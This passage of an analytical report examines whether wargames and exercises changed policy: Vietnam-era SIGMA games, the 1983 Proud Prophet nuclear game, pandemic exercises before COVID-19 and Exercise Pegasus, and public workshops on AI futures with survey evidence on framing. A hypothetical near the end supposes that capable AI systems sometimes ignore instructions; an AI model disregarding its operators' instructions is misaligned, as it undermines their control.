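|---|---|---|
| Major bombing campaign begins | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 |
| Marines land at Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
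| Length and cost of the war | Long, with over 500,000 American troops and mass protests at home | Much the same |

The players came from the departments that would plan the bombing and send the Marines, so the accuracy of the games' dates is less impressive than it seems. It was harder to foresee that bombing would fail. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) stresses that bombing kept failing in the games despite changes in scenario, rules and players.

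The control team decided how much damage bombing did and how well North Vietnam withstood it. The director of a 1964 game thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam was then able to deliver. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and he had a point about the method, since the control team's opinion settled the question he was disputing. The war later showed that the control team was right, but nobody could have established that in 1964 by playing the games.

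The games did change some minds. McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, both recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent game had shown that they would not work. Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, joined LeMay in dismissing the games. McNamara thought they put too much emphasis on human emotion and too little on rational calculations of damage.

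Officials cited the games in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. H. R. McMaster, a historian and former national security adviser, gave the Hoover panel a plausible explanation, which was that Johnson distrusted many of the advisers he had inherited from Kennedy and made decisions over Tuesday lunches with a few of them, including Bundy and McNamara. These two were among the people best placed to pass on the warning, but both thought the games were worthless.

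Johnson might have escalated even if he had read the reports. He was facing an election, and he could have expected a long war and still thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. The games failed to change the policy, but the record can't show whether better access to the president would have helped.

### Proud Prophet and the end of limited nuclear war

Schelling also came up with the idea for Proud Prophet, a secret game played in 1983. He had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara had opposed it. In November 1981 he discussed one with Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, describes what followed.

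The game began on 13 June 1983 with several hundred participants, and Schelling directed the umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would reveal the game to Moscow.

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and half a billion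 people died in the game. *Nuclear War Games* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes the journalist William Langewiesche on how deeply the players became involved.

Players in the MIT games were far more restrained, and the rules probably explain some of the difference. RAND's American team in 1956 could choose any strategy it liked. Proud Prophet was designed to test existing plans, and NATO's plans called for nuclear weapons if conventional defence failed. The game is good evidence that following those plans could lead to catastrophe, but weaker evidence that leaders would follow them.

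Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic ideas irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and immediately rejected them. These ideas included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. The encyclopedia article *Proud Prophet* goes further, stating that policymakers gave up the idea of controlling nuclear escalation and turned to stronger conventional forces, faster reinforcement of Europe, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile shield.

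The missile shield can't have resulted from the game, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, almost three months before play began. The rest of the claim is more plausible, because there was an existing policy for the game to change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced the idea of prolonged nuclear war, and a presidential directive in May called for the ability to sustain one.

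Other evidence suggests that any change was slow or partial. In the scenario for a NATO exercise in November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet began, commanders sought and received permission for "initial limited use of nuclear weapons", then escalated when that failed to stop the enemy (National Security Archive, 2016). Early use therefore remained part of what the alliance practised. This doesn't refute Bracken, since NATO had its own procedures and may have written the scenario earlier.

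The Defense Department released a heavily redacted version of the game's official report in 2012, which leaves out the findings and their implications for policy. War Room relies mainly on Bracken, on Langewiesche's article and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and served as Weinberger's stand-in. Bracken and Karber both took part in the game. War Room cites no order, budget or revised war plan that resulted from it. Bracken's smaller claim, that Weinberger learned how unprepared the government was for a crisis, is easier to accept because it concerns what one man came to believe.

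### Americans on the Soviet side

Americans also played the Soviet side in these games. RAND's Soviet team of April 1956 consisted of an American diplomat and two RAND social scientists. In Proud Prophet, Pentagon staff and intelligence analysts followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. This limits what the games can show about how Moscow would have acted. Karber concluded from Proud Prophet that the Soviet Union would answer limited nuclear strikes with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire, but Americans made the Soviet decisions in that game.

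RAND's rules also required the Soviet and European teams to behave as they thought the real governments would, while the American team could look for the best strategy regardless of politics at home. Players could therefore experiment with American strategy against predicted Soviet behavior.

The objection matters less for Pauly's findings, because Pauly was studying how American officials decide, and a real president would also have to act on an American idea of the enemy. American players also did not always misjudge their opponents. In the 1962 SIGMA game, the team playing the communist side explained that it meant to win even if it took years, while the team playing the American side seemed to want only to avoid losing.

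The official report on Proud Prophet noted that signals one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". The teams shared a language, a government and often an employer. Their similarity strengthens the finding, because real American and Soviet leaders, who might also have assumed that the other side thought as they did, would probably have understood each other even less.

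### Changed minds and old plans

The best evidence of the games' influence concerns individuals. McCone and Ball recorded their doubts about Vietnam at the time, which is stronger evidence than a recollection decades later. Davison observed a similar change in RAND's players, though he worked for RAND, which had designed the game.

There is less evidence that the games changed how strategists talked. Pauly and Emery both found that players almost never made explicit moral arguments. Emery also cites Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s, about thirty years after RAND's players had reported a "crushing responsibility". She found that strategists still discussed mass death in abstractions and euphemisms.

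The evidence that any of these games changed a war plan is weaker still. Bracken's account of Proud Prophet is the best candidate, but it lacks supporting documents. Secrecy may have kept the SIGMA results from Johnson, but publicity alone does not seem to change policy either. Schneider and Ganz compare SIGMA with recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which newspapers and television have covered widely and members of Congress have played. Players learned that American munitions would run low, but as of September 2024, the United States had not increased its stocks in response.

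## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19 and what happened in 2020

Pandemic exercises can be tested against real events more fully than most Cold War games, which rehearsed a nuclear crisis that never happened. Between 2001 and 2019, before COVID-19 arrived, organisers in the United States and Britain rehearsed several large outbreaks and wrote down what went wrong.

### Five rehearsals

| Exercise | Organiser | Players | Assumed disease |
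|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Johns Hopkins University and three partners | 12 current and former senior officials | Smallpox, spread by terrorists |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Public Health England | More than 950 people from government, the health service, prisons and local emergency planning | Severe influenza |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins | 10 prominent figures playing US leaders | An engineered parainfluenza virus |
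| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Staff from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, among others | H7N9 influenza |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Johns Hopkins, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation | 15 leaders from business, government and public health | A new coronavirus |

Dark Winter, which Perla and McGrady criticised for its high infection rate, consisted of three meetings of a simulated National Security Council over two imagined weeks. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) explains that the players' decisions affected later events as far as possible. By the thirteenth day of the game, the country had used up its vaccine and 16,000 people were ill, according to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Frank Keating,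 then governor of Oklahoma, played that role in the game and said that he and his fellow governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". O'Toole and colleagues concluded that leaders knew little about their options, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that federal and state governments would clash.

Cygnus was much closer to real working conditions. Over three days, participants mostly stayed where they would be in a real pandemic and dealt with one another by phone and email, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario began in week seven of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) found the command structure sound but the country's plans and capacity "not sufficient to cope with the extreme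 demands of a severe pandemic".

They listed 22 lessons, including that the education department should study how closing schools would affect society. Others concerned social care. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local responders doubted that the homes could take them. Nobody could count the places because private companies ran so many of them.

Clade X ran for a day and simulated twenty months of a pandemic that had killed 150 million people by the end, according to Indiana Public Media's *The Lessons Of A Pandemic Simulation*. The organisers had prepared six policy goals as background material. The first was to be able to produce new vaccines and drugs "within months not years", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Implications of Clade X for National Policy* (2022).

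The most detailed findings come from HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but could not give orders to other departments or pay them. Officials couldn't tell whether the main disaster-relief law, the Stafford Act, covered a pandemic, or whether the Defense Production Act would let them make companies produce supplies. The country could not manufacture enough masks, syringes or vaccine, and the evaluators expected other countries to keep their own stocks. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as the virus appeared.

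Event 201 was held in New York and livestreamed to the public. In the scenario, a coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people. It killed 65 million people, according to Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far* (2020). Diplomatic Courier's *A global health crisis in four parts* describes how the players had to deal with medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and communication. Because the exercise took place about ten weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan, conspiracy theorists have claimed that its organisers planned the pandemic.

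### The findings beside the event

| Problem | In the exercises | In 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortages of protective equipment | Crimson Contagion: too little made at home, and other countries keep theirs | Hospitals and care homes in both countries ran short in the spring | Foreseen |
| Unclear lines of authority | Crimson Contagion: HHS leads without the power or money to do so | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over the lead from HHS in March | Foreseen |
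| Disputes over closing schools | Crimson Contagion: districts close at different times; Cygnus: nobody has studied the effects | Schools closed almost everywhere in March, and arguments over reopening lasted into 2021 | Foreseen in part |
| Trade and travel limits | Event 201: one of the four main topics | Most countries restricted entry, and dozens limited exports of medical goods | Foreseen |
| Misinformation | Event 201: part of the communication topic | False claims about cures, masks and vaccines spread widely | Foreseen |
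| Testing | Crimson Contagion: diagnostics on a list of scarce supplies | The first American test kits were faulty, and in March Britain stopped testing people with mild symptoms at home | Foreseen in part |
| Long lockdowns | School closures of several weeks and advice on distancing | England locked down three times within a year | Missed |
| Speed of vaccines | Event 201: none in the first year | Britain approved a vaccine in December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome | Missed |

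Some of the matches are very specific. During Crimson Contagion, HHS turned down one state's request for its full allocation of ventilators based on its own view of conditions there, and the state was not prepared for a refusal. In the spring of 2020, the governor of New York and the White House argued in public about how many ventilators New York needed. In the exercise, the city of Chicago estimated that closing its schools would cost roughly $40 million a week, and state officials pointed out that some children get their only hot meals at school. Both issues came up again in 2020, but the closures lasted longer than in the exercise, where states delayed the start of term by six weeks.

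But the table pools five exercises, and no government had the findings from all five. The British government had Cygnus, which left out the Foreign Office, so nobody worked through travel or border closures. None of its 22 lessons is about stocks of protective equipment, although PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* relays a Sunday Telegraph report that the exercise had exposed a shortage.

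A fair assessment also counts the events in the exercises that did not happen. Event 201's scenario had 65 million deaths within 18 months, whereas the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million deaths linked to the pandemic over its first two years. Dark Winter included violence at vaccination sites. In Cygnus, ministers expected soldiers to help keep order at hospitals and pharmacies, but the British public mostly obeyed severe restrictions in the spring of 2020 without any soldiers. The Cygnus evaluators had noticed this weakness, writing that participants relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how people would behave.

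### What rehearsing influenza left out

Two of the five exercises used influenza. These were the government exercises, in which the people who would run a real response practised their jobs, so the influenza assumption mattered more than the count suggests.

Influenza can be treated with antivirals, and in Cygnus the health authorities gave them to everyone with symptoms, which required no testing. Ministers discussed laboratory testing only as a way to save drugs when stocks ran low. COVID-19 had no such drug in early 2020, and many infected people had no symptoms, so a government that wanted to find cases had to test for them.

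Influenza also spreads quickly. Someone infected usually falls ill within about two days, compared with about five for the first strains of COVID-19, so health workers have little time to find that person's contacts. The British strategy of 2011 therefore treated any attempt to stop a new influenza virus from spreading as a waste of effort. A government that believes this will plan for hospital beds and burials but not for keeping people at home for months. In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020).

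The starting date had a similar effect. Crimson Contagion's scenario began 47 days after the first American case. If cases double every four days, one case becomes about 3,400 in that time, and no health department can trace that many people's contacts. Players who start then skip the weeks when testing, tracing and border checks might have made a difference.

Event 201 did rehearse a coronavirus pandemic, so the mistake about vaccines has a different cause. In its scenario, there was "no possibility of a vaccine being available in the first year", according to Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model*. That was a sensible assumption, since the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. The designers could not have known how well a new method of making vaccines would work.

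The designers of Dark Winter took much of their information about how smallpox spreads from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972*, that outbreak mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians, and poor public health services in their communities made it harder to control. The paper points out that the exercise used the infection figures but left out these social conditions. COVID-19 also killed poorer people at higher rates in both countries.

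### What governments did with the correct findings

Dark Winter had the quickest apparent result. Before it, the United States had at most 15.4 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and by March 2002 a manufacturer was under contract to make 209 million. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came in between, and probably did more than any exercise to increase funding.

DHSC's *About Exercise Cygnus* says the British government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each of them. According to evidence given to the public inquiry, officials in June 2020 counted eight of the 22 lessons as complete and the other 14 as unfinished. Both statements can be true, because the government could act on a lesson without completing it.

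The work that was finished proved useful. Officials had drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which gave ministers a base for the emergency coronavirus law of March 2020. Cygnus had not covered general practice, so the health service held a follow-up, Exercise Pica, in September 2018, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Social care was the worst case among the work left unfinished. In the month from mid-March 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them untested. Local responders had questioned the plan for such discharges in 2016, but the government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so most care home managers could not read their objections before then.

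Preparing for a no-deal Brexit also took staff away from pandemic work in 2018 and 2019, which no exercise report could have prevented.

Lack of time was part of the problem in the United States. The final report on Crimson Contagion is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case. Officials had a draft by October, marked "not to be disclosed", according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The New York Times found that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to HuffPost. Nobody could have built mask factories between August and January, but lawyers could have settled which emergency laws applied. Instead, the government worked this out in March, when the president declared an emergency under the Stafford Act and invoked the Defense Production Act. Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency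 money about 46 days after the first case, although HHS had wanted more than $10 billion at once.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, found that the only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and could not easily be adapted. She also found that too many bodies shared responsibility and that governments had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks. She recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, she proposed that each government publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six months.

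### A wrong exercise or an ignored one

Hallett's conclusion combines two explanations, that the exercises were wrong and that governments ignored them. Better scenarios would address only the first problem.

If Britain had carried out all 22 Cygnus lessons by January 2020, it would have had a way of counting care home places, a study of school closures and better public messages. It would still have had no system for mass testing and no plan for a lockdown, because none of the lessons covered these. If Cygnus had instead rehearsed a coronavirus perfectly but officials had completed the same share of its lessons, about a third of the right preparations would have been ready, so the country would have been badly prepared in either case.

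The two explanations apply to different failures. The choice of influenza for the exercises doesn't explain the shortage of masks or the confusion about who was in charge, because health workers need masks in an influenza pandemic too, and that confusion doesn't depend on the virus. It does largely explain the slow decisions on testing and lockdown in February and March 2020, which probably did the most harm in Britain. In the United States, where the main findings of Crimson Contagion were right, neglect and lack of time explain more than the choice of disease does.

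A harsher criticism is that exercises leave a country worse prepared by creating false confidence, and there are signs of this. During Cygnus, health officials put out a message that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu", the exercise's name for the disease, when hospitals in the scenario were about to fill up. Civil Service World reports that Sally Davies, England's former chief medical officer, later regretted the reliance on an influenza plan. An organisation that practises one plan may come to rely on it for every similar threat.

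Anyone who read the written reports should have become less confident, because the Cygnus report said plainly that the country could not cope and HHS listed one gap after another. False confidence is more likely among people who knew only that an exercise had taken place, and secrecy made that group larger. Nobody measured officials' confidence before and after the exercises, so the criticism that they created false confidence remains a plausible guess.

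### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's first large pandemic exercise after COVID-19, changed several of these features. It simulated an enterovirus outbreak that began on a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the three main days were three weeks apart and covered emergence, containment and mitigation in turn. Participants therefore had to deal with the early period that Cygnus had skipped.

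Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and thousands of others. Beforehand, 17 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency planning in their areas, played a smaller tabletop exercise called Solaris. The organisers used their feedback to design the main scenario. The forums complained of inconsistent guidance, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Local responders in Cygnus had made similar complaints nine years earlier.

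Hefma's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that early findings from Pegasus went into a new pandemic strategy in 2026, which replaced the 2011 one. The Cygnus evaluators had suggested reviewing the old strategy almost ten years earlier, before COVID-19. In January 2026, ministers planned a fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for that summer and promised the full report for the following winter (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026). That would be about a year after the main exercise days, whereas Hallett recommended publishing within three months.

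Pegasus still rehearsed only one disease. Ministers say its lessons will apply to others, but Cygnus showed how easily the choice of a single disease can determine which measures seem worth practising. Hallett also recommended that exercises include several waves over a number of years and consider how to help vulnerable people (reproduced in Scottish Government, 2026). If organisers follow this recommendation, they would fill the gap identified in the critique of Dark Winter.

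### Rehearsing something that has never happened

The designers of these exercises could draw on extensive evidence, including the 1918 influenza pandemic, the milder one of 2009 and good models of how infections spread, but they did not anticipate long lockdowns or fast vaccines. Designers of AI games have no earlier race to RTAI to study, so they should expect to miss at least as much.

The findings that held up were mostly about institutions, and several recurred in exercises about very different diseases. Washington and the states came into conflict in a smallpox exercise in 2001 and an influenza exercise in 2019. Hospitals lacked spare capacity in both Dark Winter and Cygnus. Supplies ran out regardless of the virus. Findings that recur across diseases probably reflect how the government works. Those that appear with only one disease, such as the Cygnus lessons on distributing antivirals,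 may not apply to others.

AI exercises can use the same check. RAND's players had trouble working out who was responsible both in the games about a rogue-AI cyberattack and in those about a Chinese influence campaign. Finding the problem in both is a better reason to prepare for it than finding it in one, although the games had the same designer and similar pools of players. Intelligence Rising could run a version with its usual teams in which AI progress stalls for six years and see which of its patterns remain.

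This method cannot reveal anything that every scenario leaves out. The pandemic exercises left out mass testing because the planners' assumptions about influenza had made it look pointless before play began. After an AI game, the facilitator could ask players which measures the opening scenario's assumptions had ruled out, and start the next game at a date early enough for players to try them.

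## Public workshops on AI futures and the effect of their framing

Most of the exercises described so far explore how a crisis might unfold. In public workshops, organisers ask people with no special role in AI which future they would want and what they would give up for it. Events can't prove these preferences wrong the way the pandemic proved some planners' assumptions wrong. But the answers can mislead if they come mostly from the film, speakers or wording the organisers chose, much as a game's ending can come from its rules.

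### Why ask people outside the laboratories

The usual argument for public workshops is fairness. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, argue that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities should include everyone, "not just the privileged few". They work for Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, says people affected by a policy have a right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. There seems to be some demand for this. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

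A more practical argument is that people know things about their own lives that those working in AI laboratories don't. A care worker can say which parts of the job no machine should do without forecasting when radically transformative AI will arrive. The workshops therefore avoid much of the trouble expert games have with forecasting and casting.

The main difficulty is that people need some understanding of a technology before they can say what they want from it, and many participants get that understanding from the organisers. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2017) reports that only 9% of the British public had heard of the term "machine learning" in the Royal Society's research, although more recognised uses such as speech recognition. Most people know far more about AI now, but few have thought about how a government should respond to a race between laboratories.

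### Formats and recruitment

Organisers mostly use one of four formats, though the names overlap.

| Format | Usual size and length | How people come to take part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures workshop | A few dozen people for a day or less | Open invitation or the organisers' contacts | Imagined futures, lists of values and possible actions |
| Public dialogue | Dozens of people, often over several meetings | A research company recruits a varied group | Researchers' account of how people reasoned |
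| Citizens' panel or assembly | From a dozen to a hundred or more, over several days | Lottery, then selection to match the population | Recommendations that participants agree on |
| Deliberative poll | Hundreds of people or more, for a day or a weekend | Sample meant to represent the population | Percentages before and after discussion |

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a futures workshop in which participants first imagined desirable futures ten years ahead and the part AI would play in them, then worked out actions that could lead there. The organisers avoided seeking consensus because they thought it would lead people with minority views to keep quiet. A citizens' panel, by contrast, usually has to agree on something by its last day, which makes its output easier for a minister to use but can hide disagreements.

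In a deliberative poll, participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the questionnaire again. The results are easy to compare with those of an ordinary opinion poll, but participants can only answer the questions the organisers wrote.

Panels recruited by lottery are not fully random samples, because organisers can only choose from the people who reply. Belgium's panel on AI chose 60 people after sending out 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024). Organisers can match a panel to the population by age, region and education, but it is harder to correct for differences in people's willingness to take part. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the population strongly dislikes AI and is half as likely to volunteer as everyone else. These people would make up 11% of the volunteers and get about 7 of the 60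 places instead of 12.

Small panels also miss some views by chance. If one person in ten holds a certain view, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it. For a panel of 60, the chance is about 0.2%.

The results of open workshops depend even more on who turns up. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes two workshops for the general public whose participants included legal experts, students, priests, journalists and retirees. That mix is good for collecting ideas but is no basis for estimating what most people think.

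### Five attempts, from 2016 to 2025

In 2016 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worked with the research company Ipsos MORI on a survey of just under 1,000 people and a public dialogue about machine learning, with a focus on the next five to ten years. According to slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology, participants began with different attitudes. Some could see how the technology might affect their own lives, some thought it important for society, some were suspicious of its purpose, and some doubted that a machine could ever understand people. They kept asking who was in control, what might go wrong unexpectedly and whom they could trust, and their answers depended on what the machine was for. The Royal Society likewise recommended rules for particular uses, such as transport, rather than one set of rules for all machine learning.

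The People's Panel on AI met in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, chose 12 members of the public (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, 2023). They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and discussed them with a professional facilitator. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, 2023).

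The panel's recommendation of a global body may reflect the setting, since governments were discussing international cooperation on AI nearby and the talks were prominent in the news. Twelve people who spent the same week visiting hospitals that use AI might have put a recommendation about patients first. The recommendation may still be a good one, but it is only weak evidence that the public wants a global body most.

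Belgium's 60-member panel had more time, meeting for three weekends between February and April 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Members heard speakers from universities and business. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), sets out nine messages. The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach pupils how AI works, and Europe to take the lead on global agreements. Its more specific proposals include a licensing system for artists whose work AI imitates and a possible robot tax to pay for retraining. The panel also thought monopolies gave too much power to a few companies. None of the nine headings mentions superintelligence.

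Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used deliberative polls to ask how its AI products should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed principles for AI chatbots at the October 2023 forum. Most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact, according to Social Media Today. A second forum on AI, in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Stanford lab published the results in April 2025. It lists the two main questions as how agents should offer people proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.

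The newest of the five is a citizens' assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes how the research centre, based at the technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The organisers first surveyed 734 residents. The assembly then met in person for four full days and drew up proposals for politicians and the wider community. The EPFL AI Center acknowledges that the format limited how representative the assembly could be, since few people can give up four full days.

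### What a few headlines can do

Framing means emphasising some aspects of a subject over others. In workshops, it happens mostly through the scenarios, films, briefings and talks that participants get before or during the discussion. Most experiments on framing AI are surveys, in which researchers can randomly assign what each respondent sees.

The largest of these framing studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point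 scale, about as much as if 28 people in every 100 had moved up one point. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.25.

Many critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this, and all groups remained more worried about present harms. Their second experiment suggested that existential headlines made present harms seem less serious, by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such experiments test individuals, so they do not show whether talk of catastrophe changes what governments and funders pay attention to. A workshop's choice of scenario could shift that attention even if every participant remained worried about both kinds of harm,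 because it sets the agenda for the discussion and the final report.

Positive and negative framing has also shifted views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. It mattered little whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The speaker may matter more in a workshop, where there is more time to persuade people.

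Very short messages have less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave people a single sentence about AI, sometimes with a picture of a home assistant, a robot or a frightening AI from a film. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive sentence and 55% after one that mentioned the end of humanity. Pictures alone made no difference, but the effect of the text depended on the picture shown with it. An organiser who opens with a clip of a killer robot should therefore pay attention to the words that accompany it.

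How a race is described can also affect people's views. In a 2019 survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some Americans read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. The Musk version lowered agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. The Hawking version, which also appealed to common humanity, had little effect, as did the call to invest. People may already have heard the argument for staying ahead, or the quotations may have differed in ways the researchers had not intended. Everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people would answer without any mention of a race.

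A much smaller experiment was closer to a game. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online community estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in four ways. About half of them first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough. They tended to think cooperation more likely than the others did, the opposite of what critics of talk about an AI race would expect. With about 21 people in each group, the result only justifies running a larger experiment.

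### Briefings, definitions and the order of questions

Participants in a deliberation can question and argue about the material, which may weaken or strengthen its effect. Researchers have studied this less, but some results are useful.

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who had read a story named a wider range of possible harms from healthcare AI than a control group did, and people who had also discussed the story named the widest range. Researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm, three of which (worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the control group's answers. They measured the range with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across types. The control group scored 2.3, the story readers 2.9 and those who also discussed the story 3.7, equivalent to about 5, 8 and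 13 equally common types of harm.

This is a good reason to use stories in a workshop meant to generate ideas, but it doesn't show that stories give participants a better sense of which harms are likely. If an organiser tells stories only about harm, people will probably think of more harms but no more benefits.

The definition of AI that a group is given can shift its discussion. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on communication, describes tests of several definitions in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The two best increased people's understanding that AI finds patterns in data, and made them less likely to see it as sentient or conscious. FrameWorks then tested its most successful messages in six group conversations with 36 people. Its definitions may well be more accurate than the alternatives, but a group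 that starts from "AI finds patterns in data" is probably less likely to spend much time discussing AI systems that escape human control.

The order of questions can have a similar effect. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Before choosing, they all answered questions about whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. These questions could have affected people's choices between options only by making some features of the options matter more to them. They might have done that, since two of the questions concerned the subjects of the main findings. Asking half the participants these questions afterwards would have tested this.

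### Illustration: one question with two introductions

Suppose 60 members of the public are asked whether a company should have to pass a government safety test before it releases a more powerful AI system, even if the test delays the release by a year.

The organisers split the 60 participants at random into two rooms of 30. In the first room, the facilitator begins by saying that American companies are less than a year ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the facilitator begins by saying that companies can't yet explain why their most capable systems sometimes ignore instructions. Even if both statements are true and neither facilitator gives an opinion, people in the first room will tend to think of the year as a lead that America loses, and those in the second as time to fix a fault.

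Suppose 12 of the 30 people in the first room and 18 of the 30 in the second vote for the test. The organisers could report 40% support or 60% support, depending on which introduction they had used for everyone. But if the introductions made no difference and 30 of the 60 people were going to vote yes anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. With 100 people in each room and the same percentages, it would happen less than one time in 100. A citizens' panel is therefore too small to measure most framing effects, but a deliberative poll with 1,500 people could easily measure them.

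The panel can still use the two rooms for discussion. The facilitators can bring everyone together, read out both introductions and compare the votes. Participants can then talk about why the year looked different and vote again. They might ask for a shorter test, or for a treaty that would make China wait too.

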